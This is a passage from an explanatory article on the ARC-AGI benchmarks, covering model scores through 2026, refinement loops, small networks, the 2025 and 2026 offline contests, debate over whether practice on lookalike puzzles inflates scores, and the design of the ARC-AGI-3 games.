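| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
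| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

GPT-5.5 was the first commercial model to reach 85%, thirteen months after ARC Prize released the test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had come within half a point of 85% in February, at seven times GPT-5.5's price. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then passed two of the three averages that ARC Prize published for participants in the San Diego study, 60% and 66%, but not the third, 75%.

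ARC-AGI-2 is now saturated among the best models. Eight models on ARC Prize's list score between 92.5% and 95.8%, a spread of four tasks, which is too small to rank them. The test still separates weaker models well, including new ones. In October 2026, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%.

Early in 2026, Vahdati and colleagues asked whether the field was closing the reasoning gap or "merely masking it with scale", since the best models cost $7 to $14 a task. Costs soon fell too low for that objection to hold. Two months after Gemini 3 Deep Think, GPT-5.5 matched its score for $1.87 a task, slightly less than ARC Prize's lowest estimate for a person ($2). The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls the next model's cost per task negligible. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61.4%, about the average participant's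 score, for four cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

### Propose, check, revise

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop is a cycle in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Take the small puzzle in which a single coloured cell fills a 2 by 2 grid. A loop might go like this:

1. The system writes a program that fills the grid with the colour of the top left cell.
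2. It runs the program on the three examples. The first comes out right, but the other two come out as grids of 0s instead of 4s and 6s.
3. It gives these errors to a language model, which writes a new program that uses the coloured cell in the left column.
4. The new program reproduces all three examples, so the loop stops.

The test answer would still be wrong, because the coloured cell in the test is on the right. A loop can correct only errors that show up on the examples, which is one reason to run several loops separately and compare their answers.

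The company Poetiq built software of this kind around commercial models. According to The Decoder, the software guides a model to write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks it, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task.

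The model did not change, so all 23 points came from the loop and the extra computing. These figures do not separate the effect of the checking from the effect of spending 38 times as much. Greenblatt's 2024 experiment with GPT-4o suggests that checking matters a lot, because correcting programs raised the score far more than writing more of them.

One observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC and might not work elsewhere. Poetiq answered that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was designed for general use. Chollet and colleagues agreed that the refinement software they had seen was specialised. They thought developers could build more general versions for any task with a reliable way to check answers, and expected AI companies to build refinement loops into their own products. Within three months, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 30 points more than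 Poetiq's system for less than half the price. That fits the prediction, though it is impossible to tell from the score alone what Google had changed.

In a reasoning model, the loop runs inside the chain of thought. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its arrangement "fails the complete set requirement" and that it would try others. On another, it went back to check a single cell. A model that can't run code has to check its work by reasoning alone, so it can accept a wrong answer. Chollet and colleagues found that models at higher reasoning settings wrote more even on puzzles that did not need it.

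Other developers used evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates, produces variations on them and repeats. Jeremy Berman, who had come close to the top score in 2024, evolved rules written in plain English. English can express ideas that are awkward to code, but a computer cannot run it, so a language model has to apply each rule to the examples and may make mistakes. Eric Pang evolved Python programs, and his system built up a library of useful pieces. This resembles the solver Chollet sketched in 2019, which would reuse parts of earlier programs.

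Unlike Berman's and Pang's systems, SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also improves the language model that writes the candidates. It searches for programs, fine-tunes the model on the record of that search, and searches again with the improved model. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize stresses that it needed neither a hand-written set of grid operations nor a collection of solutions. Wind's 2020 program and the system of Li and colleagues, by contrast, both depended on hand-written code.

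Chollet and colleagues use "refinement loop" for all of these and for test-time training too, because they treat a network's weights as a kind of program that training gradually improves. ARC Prize went further in its announcement, writing that "refinement is intelligence". Like Chollet's broad use of "program synthesis", this usage covers almost every successful system, so the claim that such loops drove progress is hard to test. Distinguishing the systems by their feedback seems more useful, because running a program on the examples shows whether it fits them, whereas a model that rereads its own reasoning has no such check.

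### Very small networks

Some of the most surprising results of 2025 came from networks thousands of times smaller than a commercial language model. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and won the contest's first prize for papers. It builds on an earlier design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It handles a puzzle like this:

1. It converts the puzzle into a set of numbers, *x*. It also starts with a rough answer, *y*, and a scratchpad, *z*.
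2. It updates the scratchpad several times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
3. It uses the scratchpad to update the answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

TRM uses the same small network for every update, so it can compute for many steps without needing many parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Unlike Poetiq's software, TRM never tests a finished rule on the examples, so it has to learn during training which changes tend to improve an answer.

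Repeated updating may not matter most. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same scores, 44% and 7%, from a small transformer, the standard type of network behind language models. The network started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The whole run cost 67 cents, or about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The network trained on the examples from all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, and learned a separate label for each puzzle to tell their rules apart. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks, which helps a network that learns from all of them at once.

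CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts a new network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network has only 76,000 parameters, and a puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

It works by compression. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the information in the network and the information needed to correct its mistakes. The three example outputs of the small 2 by 2 puzzle have 12 cells in total, and each cell can have one of ten colours, so listing them takes about 40 bits. A rule such as "fill the grid with the one coloured cell" can replace the list. The rule might take as much space as the list in a puzzle this small, but it saves a great deal in one with hundreds of cells. Preferring short descriptions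 also helps to choose between rules. "Use the coloured cell in the left column" fits the examples equally well, but it takes more information because it has to specify a column.

Chollet and colleagues explain that Liao turned the length of the description into a quantity that ordinary neural-network training can reduce step by step, so there is no need to search through candidate rules. The network does have some built-in knowledge. Its core is equivariant, meaning that certain changes to the input, such as swapping two colours, change the output in the same way.

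CompressARC is impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It scored 20% without a library of hand-written operations, about the same as Wind's program scored with one on the hidden tasks in 2020. But CompressARC and the other small networks all scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM's 8% would have earned fourth place in the 2025 offline contest if it had scored the same on the private tasks.

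### The 2025 contest: 24% for 20 cents

The offline contest of 2025 ran from March to November and drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before. Chollet and colleagues give the top scores on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks:

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% |

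NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on a large collection of artificial puzzles and then used test-time training, as the ARChitects had in 2024. They also added components based on TRM. The system cost $0.20 a task. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%, and see this as evidence that the systems' reasoning still depended on knowledge acquired beforehand.

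The ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model. Their 2024 system wrote each answer one cell at a time and could not revise earlier cells. The new model starts with blanks, fills in cells all over the grid and can then revise them. The team also adapted it to two-dimensional grids and had it score each candidate answer from several perspectives, such as rotated versions of the puzzle. Chollet and colleagues call the new system a substantial improvement on the 2024 one, but it finished well behind NVARC.

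Offline scores fell from a best of 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 to 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches and found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2. They took such drops to indicate "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known ideas in new ways.

The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 varies too much between systems for a shared limitation to explain it. TRM's score fell by a factor of more than five, while that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the same survey includes, fell from 93.0% to 68.8%, a factor of 1.4. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. If a shared limitation caused the drop, the gap should not have almost disappeared as models improved. A simpler explanation is that ARC-AGI-2 is harder and that stronger systems lose less on it.

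In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching the Grand Prize score had become mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently would still take new scientific ideas. The 2026 contest tested efficiency, because it required a score of 85% within Kaggle's computing limits.

### A solver without a neural network

One system that developers tried in 2026, AlexNot, used no deep learning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle. CompressARC works on the same principle, but AlexNot's programs are explicit, so a person can read every step of the reasoning. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide its evolutionary search towards likely programs. AlexNot keeps many possible answers and estimates the probability of each.

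AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.33%). Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Wind's 2020 program, which also searched without learning, had scored 1.6% on the semi-private tasks, so this kind of search had improved greatly.

Case and Danger say AlexNot performed about as well as the top three entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The cost comparison is fair, but the score comparison is less so, because those entries were tested on private tasks. AlexNot was tested on public ones, which anyone can look at when choosing which patterns a program should recognise. Wind's program had scored twice as high on public evaluation tasks as on hidden ones.

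Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and got 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24.03% the year before. The two scores may come from different hidden tasks, so the gain is approximate. AlexNot could add to NVARC's score only by solving puzzles that NVARC missed. Li and colleagues had found something similar in 2024, when their program-writing and grid-writing models solved different puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that explicit programs can make a neural system better and easier to check, but they do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

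### The 2026 contest: four teams above 85%

The ARC Prize Foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second. The four teams shared a bonus of $150,000, and Chen won about $450,000 in all, including prizes for papers.

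EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The prize alone would not prove much, because ARC Prize had announced that 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest and that the top score would win the Grand Prize. But 91.25% is well above the original target, which three other teams also passed.

In one respect this result is stronger evidence than the commercial scores, because the private tasks are less likely to have leaked than the semi-private ones. The offline entries also had to run within Kaggle's limits. At the end of 2025, the best offline entry had scored 24% and the best commercial model 54.2%. A year later the scores were 91.25% and 95.8%, so the gap had shrunk from about 30 percentage points to less than 5.

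It is less clear how Chen did it. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but that would describe almost any leading entry since 2024. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can measure what each part of Chen's system contributes, as Akyürek and colleagues did for test-time training.

Better starting models could explain part of the jump. ARC Prize lists an August 2026 score of 42.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. That is far higher than the score of NVARC's complete system. Chen's score is more than twice Qwen's, so a better starting model cannot be the whole explanation, if Chen used one at all. Systems trained from scratch had also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It is about eleven times as large as TRM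 and scored over four times as high.

The contest had also grown. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, compared with 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest. With so many more people trying variations on published, open-source winning entries, quick progress would not be surprising even without a major new idea.

### Better models or more computing?

Commercial models' scores rose without more spending per task. Three models in the table cost about $2 a task. Of these, o3 scored 2.9% in April 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% that November, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% the following April.

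Two dollars did not always buy the same amount of computing, though, so part of the improvement at a fixed price could come from cheaper tokens and therefore more reasoning for the money. A better way to see the effect of reasoning is to run one model at several settings. ARC Prize did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
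| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More reasoning added 15 points on ARC-AGI-2 and five on ARC-AGI-1, but it didn't help on every puzzle. The model solved at least three public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the high setting that it failed at the maximum. Even at the low setting, this very cheap model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, the best verified commercial model of early December 2025. Test-time compute matters, but most of the difference in scores between the 2025 and 2026 models seems to come from the models themselves.

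Poetiq's search software, which had Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, raised the model's score by 23 points. Models without such software passed the improved score within a few months. Their developers may have trained them to do more of this checking and revising on their own.

Artificial puzzles were clearly important in the offline contest of 2025, but their role in commercial models is uncertain. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing ARC-AGI scores with their new models, so they had a reason to train on similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspected that ARC data had ended up in training, intentionally or not. Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models could by then reliably handle any kind of task if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the area and there was a way to check answers. ARC puzzles come with examples to check against,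 and a company can supply the knowledge by generating enough similar puzzles. A larger base model, more reinforcement learning and training on grid puzzles would all raise the score, and the companies have not published enough about their training to show how much each contributed.

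## What high scores on the grid puzzles show

The organisers accept that reasoning models made real progress on the grid puzzles, but they think the scores exaggerate how well the models handle anything new. A hidden test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train the model on so many similar puzzles that few of the hidden ones are really new to it.

### The claim that reasoning depends on knowledge

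ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can handle any field they know well if answers can be checked. As evidence, it cited the scores on ARC-AGI-2, AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a perfect AI score at that year's ICPC, a university programming contest. It concluded that a model's ability to reason depends on what it knows, and called this strange because human reasoning has no such limit.

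The ARC Prize Foundation took the argument further in its 2026 paper. Researchers often describe AI as "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. The Foundation thinks this unevenness simply reflects what the models have trained on. In its view, reasoning models still need training for each kind of task, but they now learn chains of reasoning instead of the task data itself.

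The pattern is real, but it could have other causes. When a field has no automatic way to check answers, it is harder to train a model and to tell whether it has succeeded. The contrast with people also seems overdrawn, since nobody reasons well about chemistry without knowing some. And the claim is hard to test unless someone measures a model's knowledge of a field before seeing how well it does, because otherwise any success can be taken as proof that the model had the knowledge.

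### How to practise for a secret test

The Foundation describes a simple way to train a model on lookalike puzzles:

1. Ask the model to invent new puzzles that resemble the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check the answers automatically and throw away the failures.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

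The Foundation says this can scale to millions of puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) explains how a generator can produce that much variety. Its generator builds each puzzle from a layout (which objects are on the grid), a selector (which of them change) and an action (what happens to them). One layout has red cells around a hollow yellow rectangle. Turning whatever is inside the rectangle green makes one puzzle, and turning whatever is above it green makes another, with a different rule. With 20 of each part, there would be up to 8,000 combinations, though some parts don't fit together. Each puzzle is a program, so it can produce any number of examples with the right answers.

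Developers can also make more puzzles from the ones they have. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes turning each puzzle into 1,000 variants by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it. These variants all follow the original rule, so they help a model ignore colour and direction but do not teach it new rules.

Chollet foresaw this danger in 2019, which is why the ARC tasks are handmade. But handmade puzzles can still be open to this kind of practice. Mondorf and colleagues' generator, for example, can express every task in ConceptARC, a handmade collection of simpler puzzles. The ARC-AGI sets are more varied and would be harder to cover.

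Keeping the test tasks secret is little protection against such practice, because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones by design. If a model has practised on something close to nearly every hidden task, the Foundation argues, it may hardly need to adapt during the test. (The same paper also states that no previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, which cannot be right if models solved it this way.)

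Training on similar puzzles does not guarantee a high score, though. Mondorf and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on generated puzzles, but the networks averaged only 17.6% and 7.4% on the team's 1,600 new puzzles. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model, averaged 63.5%.

### Green is 3 and magenta is 6

The organisers' main evidence that models have trained on ARC puzzles is a line that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while reasoning about a puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6, but ARC Prize's prompt presents the grids as digits and mentions neither ARC nor any colours. A model that knew the ten colours but assigned them to digits at random would get both right about one time in 90.

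Gemini was almost certainly exposed to ARC puzzles in training and recognised the format. The colour code has been public for years and a model could learn it from ordinary web pages, so this does not show that Gemini had memorised answers or even been trained on generated puzzles. We also do not know whether recognising the format raised the score. Chollet and colleagues believe it did, but they acknowledge that they cannot say by how much.

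Some other models are known to have trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the rules allow. *PotARCin* cites a report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so, like o3-preview.

### Asking models to state the rule

Researchers can also investigate how a model got its score by asking it for the rule as well as the answer. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, which has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480 problems.

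*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles, once as digits and once as images. In the main comparison, the models could run Python code and had one try. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people on the research platform Prolific had seen the puzzles as images.

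The researchers classed each stated rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but failed on the test. Another puzzle requires finding the bottom shape in a stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it, and got the right answer.

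The last four columns of the table show which kind of rule accompanied the correct grids:

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
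| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people, but 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule on 23.5% of the problems but produced the right grid on only 5.8%, often because it had misread the image.

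The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks. If every unclear or missing human rule had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but some of them probably were. People also saw colours, so they could not have used digit order as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply that others had used text scores to argue that models reason as people do, and that those scores do not support the argument.

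The rule a model states may not reflect how it found its answer, although the rule matched the answer grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. When they ran a subset of the problems three times, the type of rule stayed the same for only a little over half of them.

The study is good evidence that a correct grid does not prove that a model has grasped the intended idea. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model had practiced on similar puzzles, because a model could have learned the intended rule from such practice or invented a strange rule without it.

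### Changing the puzzles

If a model has learned the format too well, changing the format should hurt. Beger and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by replacing the digits with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The puzzles were otherwise identical. They ran each version of the public evaluation sets twice:

| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
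| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On average, the score fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1, about a sixth of the original score, and by 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, about a third. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits. That is plausible, but symbols may also be harder for a model to process, because its software may split them into tokens differently. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its score, and the fall would probably have been much bigger if it had mainly been reproducing memorised grids of digits.

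*PotARCin*, also from Mitchell's group, uses the same puzzle format with different questions. After studying a puzzle's examples, a model has to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of them. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

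Much of that drop comes from having to be right five times in a row. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. When asked five different questions, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when all five were of the same type. Repetition alone therefore accounted for most of the failures, though varying the questions revealed some more. The 1–8% is also hard to interpret without a human score on the same five tests. For the new puzzles, the team checked only that at least one other member could solve each in the usual way.

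The models are unreliable, though. Mondorf and colleagues gave every new puzzle ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average of the open models they tested, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This is a demanding standard, since a solver that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

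*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a tiny recursive model's score fell from 40% to zero when the researchers blanked out or scrambled the label that identifies each puzzle. Models of this kind learn each puzzle's rule in training and do not receive the examples again during the test, so the label is their only clue to which rule applies. Even a model that had learned every rule perfectly would fail without it, so the drop does not show that the model memorised answers.

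### Replies to the organisers

The offline contest of 2026 makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for high scores. Faisal reported that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, which ARC Prize never sends to outside companies. But the teams could practise on similar puzzles, as the 2025 winners had done on a large scale. CompressARC rules out such practice because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, so some puzzles can be solved without practising on others, but it solved only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

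Mondorf and colleagues also compared the patterns of activity that different puzzles produced inside the models. Puzzles that involved moving objects tended to produce similar patterns, even when their rules and settings had little in common, and the same was true of recolouring and removing. This suggests that the models represent these operations in a general way and do not just store individual puzzles. The patterns matched ConceptARC's own categories, such as "inside and outside", less well. A model could have formed such general representations by training on thousands of similar puzzles.

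People have practice too, since an adult who sees an ARC puzzle for the first time has spent decades sorting, counting and moving things. Chollet's core knowledge is a list of what that experience and human biology supply, and a model has to get it from somewhere. Some would therefore say that a model's practice is no objection. This is a fair reply to the claim that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge, but the two kinds of preparation are not equal, because hardly anyone has worked through thousands of coloured grids before taking the test.

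A bolder reply is that broad training is a legitimate route to general ability. If a model has trained on enough kinds of problems, almost any new problem will resemble something it knows, and it may not matter whether we call the result coverage or intelligence. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmarks, partly agrees, and describes the models' ability to adapt to tasks further from their training as real progress. But it expects that before a model can do well in a new field, someone will have to collect data and build a way to check answers, whereas a person can start learning from a few examples.

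### Telling practice from adaptation

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without ARC-like puzzles, and compare the scores. Marcus wanted this comparison for o3 in 2024. Commercial companies have not published one, but the winning offline systems of 2026 are open source, so outside researchers could run the test on those systems.

Researchers could also run a cleaner version of the symbol experiment, using newly made puzzles and shuffling the digits so that 3 no longer means green. The model would still be reading ordinary digits, so a large fall in its score would point to habits learned from ARC's colour code or from the order of the numbers. A small fall would rule out those habits but not practice on similar puzzles, because developers often recolour their training puzzles.

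If practice had removed the need to adapt, models should solve the puzzles with little or no reasoning during the test. The Foundation reported in March 2026 that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, which is evidence against the extreme version of its own argument. This evidence is not decisive, because a company may add the practice puzzles only when it turns a base model into a reasoning model.

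The most informative test would compare puzzles built on ideas that appear nowhere in the public tasks with familiar puzzles that people find equally hard. If models did much worse on the unfamiliar puzzles, practice would be the likely reason. If they did about as well on both, that would be strong evidence that they were adapting. Without the human comparison, a low score might only mean that the new puzzles were harder. The Foundation now thinks that private test sets must differ from anything developers can see in public to measure "true generalization".

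## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation applied this view in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games released on 25 March 2026. It deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Solvers of the earlier grid puzzles got worked examples and knew that the answer was a grid, but players of ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the rules or what counts as winning.

### What the player gets

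On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. An action sometimes produces several grids in a row, for instance to show an object sliding across the screen. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

ARC Prize's documentation lists seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Four of the keys roughly correspond to up, down, left and right, and the fifth might rotate or pick up an object. Most games use only some of these controls. Players are told which ones are available but have to find out what they do. The prompt for AI models starts, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest explains only how to reply.

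Every game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The only sign of success is that the next level appears. A player who runs out of moves can restart the level, but the restart counts as an action, and the player can't return to a completed level to improve on it, as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains.

### The first level of ls20

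Games have four-character codes, because a name could give away the goal. In the public game ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to bring it to an exit in the right form. The opening screen shows a dark grey maze, a few small objects in white, blue and orange, a row of purple dots in the top left corner and three red squares in the top right. A person might solve the first level like this:

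1. Press a direction key and see which object moves. The row of purple dots gets shorter during play, so it probably shows how many moves are left.
2. Walk around the maze. Stepping onto one of the objects changes the shape of the symbol that the player carries.
3. Notice that there is also a symbol at the exit, and guess that the two have to match.
4. Use the object to make them match, then reach the exit before the moves run out.

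Later levels keep these rules and add others. In a 2025 preview version, the second level added pellets that refill the supply of moves, the third gave the symbol a colour, and the eighth showed only part of the map (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

The Foundation designed the games to test four abilities, and the first level of ls20 needs all of them:

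- **Exploration.** The player has to get information by acting, such as by trying keys and touching objects.
- **Modelling.** The player has to turn observations into rules that predict what will happen next, such as "this object changes my symbol".
- **Goal-setting.** The player has to decide what to aim for, in this case a matching symbol at the exit.
- **Planning and execution.** The player has to find a route that is short enough, and change it if something unexpected happens.

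The grid puzzles mainly tested modelling, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires an agent to guess the goal and plan a route to it. An agent that can't do one of these fails the level, so a score of zero doesn't show which ability was missing.

The player also has to make sense of the screen. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) describes writing programs to play two of the preview games. About 80% of the code dealt with vision, such as finding the purple dots, while the planning was fairly simple. ChatGPT described the opening screen of ls20 quite well, but it picked the wrong object as the player and mistook the red squares, which probably show the player's three lives, for buttons that close a window. After a single move, it missed some changes and reported others that hadn't happened. The Foundation wanted the games to test reasoning and not perception, but this experiment suggests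 language models in mid-2025 had trouble with both.

### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in the summer of 2025 with a 30-day contest. It released three games, including ls20, and kept three others hidden for the final test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that developers submitted 12 entries, of which it tested eight on the hidden games. Five of the results were:

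| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search with a map of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search with a map, no learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

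Dries Smit of the AI company Tufa Labs built the winner, StochasticGoose. Its neural network learned during play which actions were likely to change the picture, and the agent tried those first. This made its search much more efficient than random clicking, though in the public game vc33 it clicked almost 350 times without effect before it learned which cells responded. The agent had no representation of the game's goal. The Foundation later wrote that the two top entries tried as many actions as possible and relied on chance to win.

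Explore It Till You Solve It, the entry by Rudakov and colleagues, searched each game without any learning. It divided the screen into patches of one colour and clicked first on those that looked like buttons. It kept a map of every screen it had seen and always headed for the nearest action it had not yet tried. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed ten levels of the hidden games. An agent that chose actions at random completed six, and Fluxonian, the GPT-4.1 entry, completed five. Fluxonian had only one run, so the difference between five and six means little, but a language model that understood the games should have done much better than chance.

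However, Fluxonian also had the second-highest score. ARC Prize ranked the entries by levels completed but calculated scores by comparing each agent's number of actions with that of human players. The two measures can produce very different rankings.

ARC Prize concluded that random search worked too well on some preview games and that the number of actions taken clearly distinguished people from AI. For the full version, it tested games against random play, added the undo button, showed players which controls were available and limited how long an agent could keep trying. It also decided to measure human performance in supervised sessions, because people who played online could have practised before logging in.

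### The rules for making a game

Gregory Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the Foundation hired eleven game developers. Each game started as a half-page description, which the rest of the team criticised. The developer then built a prototype for the team to play. Finally, people who had never seen the game tried to finish it, and if they could not, the developer had to rework it.

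As in the grid puzzles, players should need only core knowledge. The list of core knowledge now includes gravity, momentum and bouncing, but no longer includes counting. Games may not contain letters, numerals, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Each game combines several rules, and later levels are harder because they combine what the player has already learned.

Games also had to differ from existing video games and from each other. To compare two games, the designers asked how much shorter one program that solves both would be than two separate programs combined. If it was at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too similar. This test is lenient. If each game needs a 1,000-line program and 800 of those lines are the same, a joint program would need 1,200 lines. That is 40% shorter than 2,000, so the games would pass.

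To rule out lucky wins, the designers had an automated player take up to a million random actions in each game. A game passed only if the player won no level after the first. They also mapped the states a player could reach in each level and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of once in 10,000 attempts. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, but the designers accept some luck on first levels, which serve as tutorials. Click games are harder to win by luck because the player can click on any of 4,096 cells, whereas ls20 has only four moves.

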